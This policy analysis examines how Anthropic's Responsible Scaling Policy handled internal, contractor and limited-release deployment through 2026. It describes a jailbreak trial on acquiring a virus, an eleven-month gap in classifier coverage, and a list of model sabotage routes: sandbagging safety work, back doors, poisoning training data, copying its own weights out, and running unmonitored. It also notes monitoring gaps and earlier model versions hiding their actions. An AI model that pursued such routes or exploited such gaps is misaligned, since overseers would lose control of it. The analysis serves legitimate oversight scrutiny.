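Anthropic also argued that a jailbroken model is often a worse assistant. It divided 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only internet search, the second had a model without safeguards, and the third had a model with safeguards plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the group with only internet search, even though it had an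 extra day because of technical problems. With eight people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit from the jailbroken model, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would be equally weak.

The drawbacks are harder to assess. The classifiers need extra computing power, which Anthropic described only as "moderate", and they block some legitimate work. In the experiment on quick fixes, the new classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of requests from a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%. That was an experimental system tested on an unusually sensitive subject, so customers probably saw a much lower rate.

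In its February 2026 post on version 3.0, Anthropic reported that complying with the standard had led it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers. It judged that the ASL-3 standard as a whole "did prove feasible". According to its page of policy updates, by April 2026 Anthropic had finished an internal study of how new rules on keeping users' data could improve its safeguards.

### Who was covered

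The documents from May 2025 support different conclusions about each group of users.

| Use | Safeguards documented | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai and Anthropic's API | Full safeguards | How often they failed in practice |
| Partners' clouds | Full safeguards, with some technical differences | How Anthropic met each criterion there |
| Trusted users | Substitute controls | How many users were exempt, and the detailed case for the substitutes |
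| Government customers | Nothing specific | Whether any agency had an exemption |
| Employees | Nothing specific on using the model | Whether classifiers or substitute controls applied |
| Research versions without refusal training | Nothing specific | Who had access, and under what controls |

For public users, the classifiers mattered most on the API because developers there, unlike users of Claude.ai, can write the opening words of the model's answer. This sometimes leads the model to continue with something harmful. Anthropic acknowledged the weakness but said its ASL-3 commitments relied mainly on safeguards outside the model, which would still check the answer.

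Anthropic promised that partners' clouds would have consistent classifiers and the same exemption rules as its own service. It also monitored traffic and fixed jailbreaks on those clouds, with "some technical implementation differences". For confidentiality reasons, Anthropic withheld its account of how it met the other criteria on those clouds, so outsiders cannot verify that the protection was equivalent.

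Customers could apply for an exemption if the classifiers would block legitimate work. Anthropic manually checked that each applicant was a genuine organization, had basic security and had followed the usage rules. It continued to monitor exempt customers, looked for leaks of their access keys, and could turn the classifiers back on if it suspected misuse.

Anthropic also had to show that these controls were as good as the safeguards they replaced. In the public copy of the Safeguards Report, the entry for this requirement refers to two sentences on vetting. Elsewhere, Anthropic briefly argues that an attacker is unlikely to exploit an exemption. The full internal version may contain a better argument.

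Anthropic did not discuss government customers in either of its reports on the ASL-3 safeguards. Presumably the full safeguards applied to government agencies by default, as they did to other customers, and agencies could apply for exemptions in the same way. The reports do not show whether any did.

The lack of information about employees is more surprising, because the policy's definition of Deployment Standards names them as users. The Safeguards Report covers seven ways an attacker might get lasting help from a model, including jailbreaks, stolen weights and the abuse of a customer's exemption. None involves an employee who simply asks a model inside the company for help. Anthropic kept the details of its threat models secret, so it may have considered this case privately.

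By then, Anthropic had put in place the limits it had planned in 2024 on employees' access to the weights, but these could not stop an employee from misusing the ordinary chat tool.

Many of the people who used versions without refusal training, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only" models, were neither employees nor weapons experts. Anthropic hired outside participants for the trial on acquiring biological weapons. In the jailbreak trial, it gave eight people with no biology experience an unguarded model and up to 16 hours to plan how to get a virus. This trial was informative because its conditions were close to those the safeguards were meant to prevent. Anthropic did not describe in its published accounts how it vetted the participants, recorded their sessions or prevented them from keeping the answers, though it may well have done all three.

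### Use before the release

Anthropic employees were using Claude Opus 4 before its launch on 22 May. The company told staff to spend at least an hour exploring near-final versions of the two new models and received more than 100 formal reports of problems, about half of which concerned Claude Opus 4. Staff also used the models for ordinary work, and some people outside the company took part in a pilot.

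According to the record, Anthropic carried out most of the steps the policy required before a release. It tested several partly trained versions of the model, some without refusal training, and combined the highest scores from any of them. A separate internal team criticized the results. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Anthropic also wrote the Safeguards Report and shared the report on the model's abilities with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

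There is much less evidence about the safeguards during the pilot. If employees' use counted as deployment, the changelog of version 2.0 called for access controls and monitoring once the model needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the pilot for signs that the model had hidden goals, so it must have kept some records. It did not say whether it looked for misuse by employees or whether the classifiers were running. It also did not say when it concluded that it could not rule out the threshold, so it is unclear how much of the pilot came after that.

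Anthropic's wording suggests that it did not consider the pilot to be deployment. In the system card, it called conversations with an unfinished version of the model "pre-deployment testing usage". In the Safeguards Report, it promised a review before deploying a new model or putting an existing one on a new "product surface", meaning another app or service. In both places, deployment starts when customers get the model. In that sense, the ASL-3 Deployment Standard did not apply to Claude Opus 4 until launch day, despite the definition that counted employees as users.

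### Eleven months without classifiers

The system card mentions another group of users, workers hired through outside companies who compare the models' answers, test their safety and try to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic uses the results in training. Neither of the ASL-3 reports mentions the platforms on which these contractors work. Contractors held 133 million chats on those platforms without classifiers against biological weapons, until April 2026. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes this as an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier.

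According to The Next Web, Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That reasoning fits its view that an attacker would need help over weeks or months. But in the Safeguards Report, Anthropic had admitted that it could not say with confidence how likely an attacker was to get what they needed in a short time. It had also written that a period in which the classifiers failed and harmful answers got through would be worse than one in which a universal jailbreak was available, though it expected such failures to be rare.

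Anthropic also wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its first Risk Report, from February 2026, had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, so Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. The Next Web reported a second failure on the same platforms, involving a few contractors at data-labeling companies. Anthropic confirmed that failure after an outside tip in April 2026.

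In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi was grateful that Anthropic had disclosed so much voluntarily. He found the August report moderately reassuring overall, provided Anthropic had not left out the worst problems. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those it reported, but had not expected to hear about all of them.

Version 2.2 applied to most of the gap. It allowed substitute controls whether the contractors counted as internal users or as trusted outsiders, so the lack of classifiers did not by itself break the rules. But someone had to decide that the substitutes were adequate, and Anthropic could hardly have decided this about platforms it had not considered a risk. A breach of the Deployment Standard is therefore likely, even if none of the chats did any harm.

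One check in the Safeguards Report might have caught the problem. Anthropic had promised to keep an inventory of its deployed models "across different surfaces" and to assess whether it could still run classifiers on each. But a company that thought of deployment as something it did for customers could easily have left a platform for contractors off the list, because such a platform is not a product.

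## Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (2026): publicly deployed and internally deployed models

Anthropic rewrote the policy for the second time on 24 February 2026, while the contractors' platforms still lacked classifiers against biological weapons. Earlier versions had listed the safeguards a dangerous model would need before the company could deploy it. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to keep its existing safeguards and publish regular risk assessments, but stopped setting binding safeguards for future models. It also began to distinguish "publicly deployed" from "internally deployed" models, and the assessments cover the two groups differently.

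### From safeguards to reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) centers on a table of four thresholds. For each, Anthropic gives its own plan and a separate recommendation for the whole industry.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
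| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Protections at least as strong, for a wider range of uses | A similar argument that holds against well-resourced attackers |
| High-stakes sabotage | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that models will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research | Goals for security, logging, alignment tests and red-teaming, with published results | Strong arguments about users, thieves, insiders and the models themselves |

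The first threshold is the old weapons threshold without radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that reached the old threshold had to meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, with its seven criteria, and the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic now promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, though the details may change. It lists classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, access controls for trusted users, red-teaming, bug bounties, threat intelligence and security controls.

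The policy links the phrase "ASL-3 protections" to the May 2025 announcement about Claude Opus 4. The benchmark is therefore what Anthropic did for that model, and the seven criteria are gone. This makes little difference for customers, because Anthropic described the safeguards on their use of the model in detail at the time. It matters more for employees, because Anthropic published nothing specific about the safeguards on their use, so it is hard to tell what it has promised to maintain.

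For more capable models there is no ASL-4, because Anthropic had found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

The sabotage threshold is the most important one for internal use. A model reaches it when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is moderately good at working independently and deceiving people. Such a model must also plausibly be able to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic calls the items in its table "capability or usage" thresholds, and this one depends on both, so a model in storage cannot reach it, however capable it is. Anthropic expected the threshold to apply first to models that AI companies use extensively themselves, because these could interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence about their own safety.

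This was the first threshold to depend partly on a model's role inside the company. But Anthropic commits only to reporting when the threshold is reached. It expects to be able to show that its models will not commit such sabotage, but says it cannot guarantee this.

The rewrite also removed the research-automation threshold (AI R&D-4), and with it the requirement for an affirmative case about misaligned goals. GovAI noted that Risk Reports might contain some of the same analysis. The nearest replacement for AI R&D-4, the new threshold for automated research, is much higher. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult".

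Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each model it covers, the report describes the tests, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the same risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

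Once Anthropic has described a safeguard in a Risk Report, the policy requires it either to keep its practice in line with the description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". If a report describes how the company monitors its staff's use of a model, for example, Anthropic may later stop the monitoring, but it must report the change. The August 2026 Risk Report has a long appendix on the monitoring of internal use and a section on a review before internal deployment, although the policy does not require such a review.

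### Reasons and objections

Until February 2026, Anthropic called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It gave three main reasons for dropping this commitment.

First, if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. Second, Anthropic had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these tests did not prove that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial it had supported was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they end. Third, a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which considers security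 against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

These reasons are stronger for some kinds of deployment than for others. A company that delays a release loses customers to its rivals, and no company can on its own stop a determined state. But Anthropic does not need its rivals' cooperation to restrict what its own staff can do with a model. Competition still matters here, because such restrictions would slow its research somewhat, but nothing suggests that they are impossible.

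GovAI added that the old policy had given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could have forced it to pause. Its reviewers at first disliked the rewrite, mainly because they thought Anthropic was more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks without the promise to pause. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and they thought a report in which Anthropic called the risk too high but defended deployment anyway would not have the same effect.

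They became more positive after studying the details. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and a footnote in the old policy already allowed it to weaken its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. They preferred an honest statement of these limits to a promise the company would not keep. They also welcomed the coverage of internal models, whose test details Anthropic had previously expected to share only with the US government.

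Their remaining objection was that Anthropic would be assessing itself, since it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Version 3.0 required an outside review only if a report covered a "highly capable" model (one past the automated-research threshold) and left out information that a safety researcher would need. Since version 3.2, the Trust has been able to request a review. GovAI suggested that Anthropic could also have required the board's approval before deploying models above a certain level of ability. This would have restored a check on the deployment decision.

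Anthropic retained two promises to delay, both limited to highly capable models. If it is clearly ahead of every competitor, it will delay "AI development and deployment" until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors can make such arguments, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither promise depends much on what "deployment" means, because the delay covers development as well.

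Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) made explicit that a pause is optional in all other cases. The company used this freedom when it paused general releases in November 2026. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which announced the pause, still called stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable".

The pause shows that Anthropic can hold a model back without a formal commitment, which is evidence against GovAI's main worry. It is less informative about the policy, because no rule in version 3.4 clearly required the company to delay the release. The rules provide even less basis for Anthropic's decision to delay full internal deployment of a frontier model, since they do not make internal deployment conditional on any particular safeguard.

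### Public, internal and neither

Anthropic now writes of "internally deployed models" and of decisions "to internally deploy" them, which settles that use inside the company is a kind of deployment. But neither version 3.0 nor version 3.4 defines "publicly deployed" or "internally deployed", and it isn't clear where either category begins.

Internal deployment could begin when a model writes its first answer in reinforcement learning, when testers first question it, or when employees start using it for their work. The last reading seems the most natural, because Anthropic's "pre-internal-deployment" review would make little sense if a model were already internally deployed during training. On this reading, a Risk Report does not have to cover a model just because it is undergoing reinforcement learning or safety testing. Anthropic may still discuss these stages once a report covers the model,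 and the August report has sections on monitoring and isolating models during training and testing.

The categories also apply to models, not to uses. Once a model is public, the Risk Report must cover it, and the analysis should include employees' use of it. But a report can cover a model and still miss one of its uses, as the February 2026 report did with the contractors' platforms.

A model released only to customers Anthropic selects fits neither category. Suppose Anthropic gives a new model to twenty banks to look for weaknesses in their software. The public can't use the model, but the banks aren't part of Anthropic.

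- If the model counts as publicly deployed, the next Risk Report must cover it, and if it is significantly more capable than earlier models, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it deploys it.
- If it counts as internally deployed, both duties depend on whether Anthropic judges it to be significantly riskier than certain other models.
- If it counts as neither, the policy requires no report on it at all.

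Some evidence supports the first reading. When version 3.0 came out, Anthropic said that Risk Reports would quantify risk "across all our deployed models", which would include the banks' model. This summary was too broad, however, since the policy leaves out many internal models. In a separate risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected organizations, Anthropic counted that model among those it had "released". So in practice the company does not seem to treat limited release as internal use, but it has not written this into the rules.

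Anthropic also does not define "large-scale, fully autonomous research", the only internal use that automatically brings a model into the Risk Report. If 5,000 copies of a model ran experiments for a week, the research would be large-scale, but Anthropic could say it was not fully autonomous if an engineer chose the question and read the results every evening. The model might still belong in the report under the general test of significantly greater risk, but Anthropic would have to make that judgment.

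### The scope in versions 3.0 and 3.4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the two categories but changes most of the surrounding text.

| Question | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Which date decides what the report covers? | The day of publication | A "coverage date" up to 30 days earlier |
| Which public models must it cover? | All | All, as of the coverage date |
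| Which risks can bring in an internal model? | Those from any of the four thresholds | Those from high-stakes misalignment or automated research |
| With which models does Anthropic compare it? | Its public models | Models in an earlier Risk Report |
| Which internal models are always included? | Those deployed for large-scale, fully autonomous research | The same |
| Which safeguards must it describe? | Those that Anthropic is implementing | Those in place on the coverage date |
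| Which internal models need a separate analysis within 30 days? | Any that the Risk Report would have to cover | Those with significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risks than any model Anthropic has publicly analyzed |

The narrower list of risks is the most important change. For example, Anthropic might train a model for a small team of its own virologists that is poor at writing code and does little by itself, but is far better than any public model at explaining how to alter a virus. Version 3.0 would require the next Risk Report to cover this model because of the weapons risk, while version 3.4 allows Anthropic to leave it out until it deploys the model publicly.

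Anthropic could defend this change with its May 2025 argument that the danger from weapons comes mainly from large numbers of users, since an internal model has few. But someone could still steal the virology model, and "internal" access is sometimes broad, as the contractors' 133 million chats showed. The change probably matters little while Anthropic's strongest models are general, because a model that improves a great deal at biology will usually improve at AI research too. It would matter more if the company began to train specialized models.

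Anthropic did not announce the change in its changelog. It came after version 3.1, in which a footnote still counted the risks from every listed threshold, and most likely in version 3.3. The changelog entry for 3.3 mentions "minor terminology changes" and a refined approach to "off-cycle updates", which are analyses of single models between Risk Reports. The new wording also refers to "high-stakes misalignment", which matches a new name for the sabotage threshold, and version 3.1 still used the old name. Versions 3.2 and 3.4 are less likely because the entry for 3.2 concerns only the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the entry for 3.4 describes five changes in some detail, including one to the coverage date in the same paragraph, so it would probably have listed this change too.

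Anthropic had already changed the comparison in version 3.1, also without listing the change in the changelog, which named three other points and mentioned "minor edits for style or clarity". The change is not purely stylistic, because it can bring internal models into scope or take them out. For example, if Anthropic has just released a powerful model that no Risk Report has covered yet, an equally risky internal model would have been out of scope under version 3.0 but is in scope under version 3.1.

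The new comparison weakens over time. Once a Risk Report has covered a risky internal model, that model becomes part of the standard for later reports. An equally risky successor need not appear in the next report, even if no public model is comparably risky. If the rule is taken literally, the original model could also be omitted, because it cannot pose greater risks than itself. Anthropic probably did not intend this, and it can include models voluntarily. Models deployed for large-scale autonomous research would stay in the report regardless.

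### From first use to disclosure

The schedule of Risk Reports and the 30-day rule determine how soon outsiders hear about a risky internal model. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a model, in either a system card or another public document, within 30 days of determining that the model meets the test.

The 30 days start when Anthropic decides that the model is risky enough, not when employees first use it, and the policy sets no deadline for that decision.

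An imaginary model shows how this works under version 3.4. The August 2026 Risk Report's date and coverage date are real, and the rest is invented.

| Date | What happens | What Anthropic must publish |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | Coverage date of the August Risk Report | Nothing yet |
| 20 July | Employees begin to use the new model for coding | Nothing |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the Risk Report | Nothing on this model, which employees began to use after the coverage date |
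| 10 September | Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater automated-research risks than any it has publicly analyzed | The 30 days begin |
| 10 October | The 30 days end | An analysis of the model |
| 2 January 2027 | Coverage date of the next Risk Report; employees still use the model | Nothing yet |
| 1 February | Anthropic publishes the next Risk Report | An assessment of the model and a review of the decision to deploy it in July |

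In this case, the public learns about the model 82 days after employees start using it, and 52 of those days pass before the 30-day period begins. If Anthropic reached its conclusion only on 20 December, it would have until 19 January to tell the public. If it never reached that conclusion, and didn't use the model for large-scale autonomous research, it would not have to tell the public.

The coverage date matters if Anthropic reaches its conclusion sooner. If it had done so on 5 August, version 3.0 would have required the August report to cover the model. Under version 3.4, Anthropic could have left the model out of that report and would have had until 4 September to publish a separate analysis.

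Anthropic introduced the coverage date so that it could make the reports more thorough without adding last-minute developments, which is reasonable for a document that has to remain useful for months. The company may include later information but does not promise that it will be complete. In August, however, Anthropic used the full month allowed between the coverage date and publication, and Zvi remarked that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. A model that employees start using the day after the coverage date could stay out of Risk Reports for about seven months, one until the current report comes out and six until the next. During that time, only the 30-day rule would require Anthropic to mention it.

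The 30-day rule may have become weaker for models used in autonomous research. In version 3.0, it applied to every internal model that belonged in a Risk Report, including any model deployed for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Version 3.4 states the test for the 30-day rule separately and does not say that these models are automatically included. The rule arguably still covers them, because the policy treats this use as a sign of significantly greater risk. But Anthropic could also argue that it has already analyzed a model with similar risks and can therefore wait for the next Risk Report.

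The last step is a review of past decisions. When Anthropic has internally deployed a model between two Risk Reports, the later report must discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable given new information. In the example, the review comes more than six months after employees began using the model. It could expose poor judgment and improve the next decision, but it can't prevent harm from the deployment under review.

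It may also miss models that Anthropic no longer uses. The review applies to models that belong in the report, which include an internal model only if it is deployed on the coverage date. If Anthropic withdrew the imaginary model in December, the policy, read literally, would require neither an assessment nor a review in February, though the public would still have the analysis from October.

If Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, it must publish its analysis of that model at the same time.

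Version 3.4 also guarantees fewer employees a full report. Under version 3.0, all staff with ordinary clearance would receive it without redactions. Version 3.4 requires that at least 200 employees receive the full version and that the rest get one with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information might be too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. Employees can still report possible breaches anonymously, but fewer of them will know everything the company has concluded about a model they use.

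### Employees, insiders and less restricted tools

The strictest passage on internal use in any version of the policy is in the column of recommendations. At the automated-research threshold, a developer should be able to argue that "even malicious employees" and others with the highest level of access could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. The argument must account for internal tools that may be less restricted than products and for insiders who might alter a model without permission.

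Anthropic thinks this will probably require a usage policy for staff, strong internal barriers, and controls or monitoring to stop people from getting around the rules. These should apply to employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO". Such controls would address two omissions from earlier versions. Version 2.2 had excluded the employees with the most access from the ASL-3 Security Standard, and no earlier version had considered that a company's own leaders might misuse its models. But this is a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally.

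Anthropic's own plan is to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behavior by people or models, and training that conflicts with Claude's published constitution. This resembles the 30-day logs of internal use in version 1.0. The new logs would cover much more than a model's inputs and outputs, but Anthropic gives no minimum period for keeping them.

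These logs might show that an employee had asked an unrestricted internal model for help with a nerve agent, but they would not stop the model from answering. A classifier or a limit on access could stop it, but the company's own column mentions neither for staff at this threshold.

The plan is also less firm than the words "we will" in the table suggest. Anthropic notes in a footnote that the column only summarizes commitments made elsewhere. Several of these, including the one about logs, come from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments", though it promises to report whether it achieves them.

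Anthropic has met at least one goal early. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company wanted its own testers to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined by 1 January 2027. It built an automated red-teaming system, compared it with bounties run between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. This should help protect the public from customers who misuse Claude, but not from an employee who has no classifier to get around.

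Anthropic has set a high threshold for all these measures and has revised its definition twice. Version 3.0 kept the old test for AI R&D-5, which was two years of progress in a single year. Since version 3.1, the threshold has been reached if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Version 3.4 made the second condition harder to meet. Progress must now be twice as fast as it would have been without AI's help, and also twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed significantly. If AI doubled the pace but other factors slowed it, the second condition would not be met.

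A model could therefore do half of the company's research without triggering the recommendations on insiders. Anthropic may have approached or passed the automated-research threshold by late 2026. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item that cites the Financial Times, reported in November that the company had activated part of the policy. The item linked this news to criticism of the race toward AI that can build itself, which suggests but does not establish that the activation concerned this threshold.

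Some controls on employees' use of models have come from outside the policy. After the pause in higher-risk training, Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. This monitoring is "offline", so it examines a model's actions afterward. The company was also building controls to stop employees from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations", whereas the industry recommendation concerns engineers who do so deliberately.

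## Models used internally or released to a few: Claude Opus 4.6 and the Mythos models

The hardest question the policy raised about Claude Opus 4.6 was whether the model could do the work of Anthropic's junior researchers. On 10 February 2026, with version 2.2 still in force, Anthropic announced that the model had not crossed the research-automation threshold (AI R&D-4). It added that confidently ruling this out now took more subjective judgment than the company would like.

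A model past the AI R&D-4 threshold needed an affirmative case about misaligned goals. Anthropic wrote something close to one for Claude Opus 4.6 anyway. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report, to the AI R&D-4 standard, for every later frontier model that exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, so that its compliance with the policy would not depend on a debatable judgment about what a model could do. It had already tried the format in a pilot report on the state of risk in early summer 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and had shown METR the passages it withheld from the public.

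The report on Opus 4.6 was therefore formally voluntary, but close to being required. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to treat a model as past a threshold unless it could show that the model fell well short, and Anthropic found this "increasingly difficult" to show. Because of its promise, Anthropic didn't have to decide whether the model had passed the threshold. The promise was looser about timing than the policy, which required the safeguards for a threshold before deployment. Anthropic published the sabotage report shortly after the launch, though it may have finished an internal version earlier.

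### What the sabotage report says about internal use

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* says that Opus 4.6, like the company's other frontier models, was "deployed first within Anthropic, then released externally". Nine months earlier, Anthropic had described early conversations with Claude Opus 4 as "pre-deployment testing usage". So the company was already referring to internal use as deployment two weeks before version 3.0 of the policy introduced the term "internally deployed".

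The report concerns harm from the model's own actions and leaves out employees who misuse it. Anthropic examined eight ways in which sabotage could lead to a later catastrophe. Six of them take place inside the company:

- doing safety research badly on purpose, a little at a time
- sabotaging a few important experiments
- planting back doors in code
- corrupting the training data of later models
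- copying its own weights to an outside server
- running unmonitored on the company's computers for a sustained period

The other two involve sabotage at other AI developers and in governments. Anthropic focused on its own offices because its models get their most powerful permissions there first, have access to the most computing power, and can most influence later AI development.

An automated monitor checked at least 10% of the prompts that most employees sent through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. People had to review code before it went into shared codebases, and other controls blocked some risky actions by some agents. But the automated monitors did not cover every internal tool, and Anthropic had not tested them end to end. The company rated its monitoring a weak defense against a model running unsupervised on its systems.

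Customers' use had no monitoring for sabotage beyond ordinary ways for people to report problems. The published safeguards against weapons, by contrast, mostly concerned customers.

Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was "very low but not negligible". It relied mainly on evidence that the model had no persistent hidden goals and would have been poor at concealing them. It also noted that Claude did not usually do any critical part of the research process without frequent human involvement.

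Near the end of the report, Anthropic listed developments that would cast doubt on this conclusion. One was deploying a new model for broad use, "including internally", without assessing its goals and its ability to hide them. Another was using a model in a sensitive setting where fewer than 25 technical employees could see what it was doing. Small-scale use before the assessment was acceptable if the model had meaningful oversight whenever it could affect the real world. These conditions limit how far the report's argument applies. They resemble a rule for when internal use may begin, but they do not bind the company.

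METR (2026) conducted an external review of the report's 11 February version and then of a revised version dated 3 March. It published the reviews on 12 March, so they could inform later decisions but not the release of Opus 4.6.

### Mythos Preview inside the company

By the time METR's reviews came out, Anthropic's staff were already using a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Early signs in its training had worried the company enough that, for the first time, it set aside 24 hours for an alignment review before widespread internal use. According to the model's system card, Anthropic wanted assurance that the model would not cause damage when interacting with the company's own systems. The model passed, and Anthropic gave staff access to an early version on 24 February 2026.

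The model must have produced outputs before that date, both in training and in the review. Under Version 1.0, those outputs would have counted as deployment. In the system card, Anthropic instead wrote of "deploying" the model for widespread internal use, which supports the view that internal deployment now begins when employees in general start working with a model.

Version 3.0 took effect on the same day. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to decide whether Mythos Preview had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, a judgment that had already been difficult for a weaker model. If the model had crossed it, or if Anthropic could not show that it fell well short, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case before deployment. Version 3.0 had no such requirement. Anthropic's most capable model therefore went into internal use under the less demanding rules, though the published documents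 do not suggest that Anthropic timed the rewrite to suit the model.

Anthropic also published its first Risk Report, which dealt mainly with Opus 4.6, with version 3.0. METR noted that the section on automated research made no claims about more capable models, and so did not apply to Mythos Preview. Version 3.0 may have allowed this omission, because it required the report to cover an internal model only if Anthropic had determined that the model could pose significant additional risks. METR also found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion about Opus 4.6, partly because it relied on a survey about the model's use that had too small a sample and poorly framed questions.

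Staff soon used Mythos Preview more autonomously than any earlier model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, says the model could not manage access controls but had the opportunity to perform most of the actions involved in the six kinds of internal sabotage. Anthropic therefore could not rely on limited permissions to rule out any of the six. In rare cases, earlier versions of the model had also actively hidden what they were doing.

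Anthropic judged the overall risk from misalignment to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". While developing the model, it had found errors in its own training, monitoring, testing and security. It did not think these errors were dangerous at the model's level of ability, but said the same rigor would not be enough for more capable models.

### A few partners and no general release

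Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic wanted defenders to benefit from this ability before attackers did, so it gave the model to a few partners through a program called Project Glasswing, for defensive cybersecurity only. Outside testers, including government organizations, also received it for safety evaluations.

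In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic said that the policy had not required it to withhold the model from general release. The policy has no threshold for cyberattack abilities. It does cover novel chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic thought the danger from these would have been low even after a general release, though with substantial uncertainty.

The steps that Anthropic took had different origins:

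| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 24-hour review before widespread internal use | Voluntary |
| Access for selected partners only | Voluntary, as Anthropic stated |
| Weapons classifiers, with controls on exemptions | The policy's promise to maintain the ASL-3 protections |
| Published analysis of how the model changed the risks | Required by the policy if this was public deployment, or if Anthropic had determined that internal use posed significant additional risks |
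| Separate document on misalignment | Not required by the policy, but consistent with the promise made with Opus 4.5 |

The fourth step depends on definitions that the policy does not contain.

### Whether the partners' access was public deployment

Anthropic never directly said whether giving partners access to the model counted as public deployment. Under the policy, it must publish an analysis when it "publicly deploys" a significantly more capable model. In the system card, Anthropic described this duty as applying when "we release" such a model, and then provided the analysis. That suggests it regarded the partners' access as public deployment, or at least treated it the same way. But in a footnote in the same document, Anthropic explained that it had changed a section's heading because "the model has not been released". The *Alignment Risk Update* says the model has been released to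 "a small set of external customers".

The answer affects whether Anthropic published on time. Both documents are dated 7 April, and the update describes the customers' access as already under way. The analysis was late if the customers had the model before that day and their access counted as public deployment. If public deployment means general access, their access created no duty to publish anything.

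Version 3.0 separately required Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used internally could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic published its analysis of Mythos Preview 42 days after employees got access to the model, so it met the deadline only if it made that determination on or after 8 March.

Anthropic may never have made such a determination. It could argue that a "very low" risk is not significant, even if it is higher than before. But it considered the increase important enough to warrant a report of nearly 60 pages, and it said the model had the potential to significantly affect its previous risk assessment. The second argument seems stronger to an outsider, but the policy leaves the judgment and its timing to the company.

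Because Mythos Preview was available to partners but not to the general public, Anthropic left all risks from external use out of the *Alignment Risk Update*. These included sabotage at other AI developers and in governments, both of which Anthropic had examined for Opus 4.6.

Releasing a model to only a few users reduces the danger from misuse more than the danger from misalignment. The partners were using Mythos Preview to look for security flaws, so if the model deliberately overlooked some, it could endanger many people who had never used it. By August, after a wider release, Anthropic's list again included both kinds of outside sabotage.

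### One model in two forms

Anthropic made the wider release on 9 June 2026, offering its next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with extra safeguards that blocked high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos 5 went to users who already had Mythos Preview, including the Glasswing partners.

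The underlying model was plainly in public deployment through Fable 5, so the next Risk Report had to cover it. Anthropic also had to publish an analysis at launch if the model was significantly more capable than those it had already analyzed. In the joint system card, Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had trained and included evaluations under the policy.

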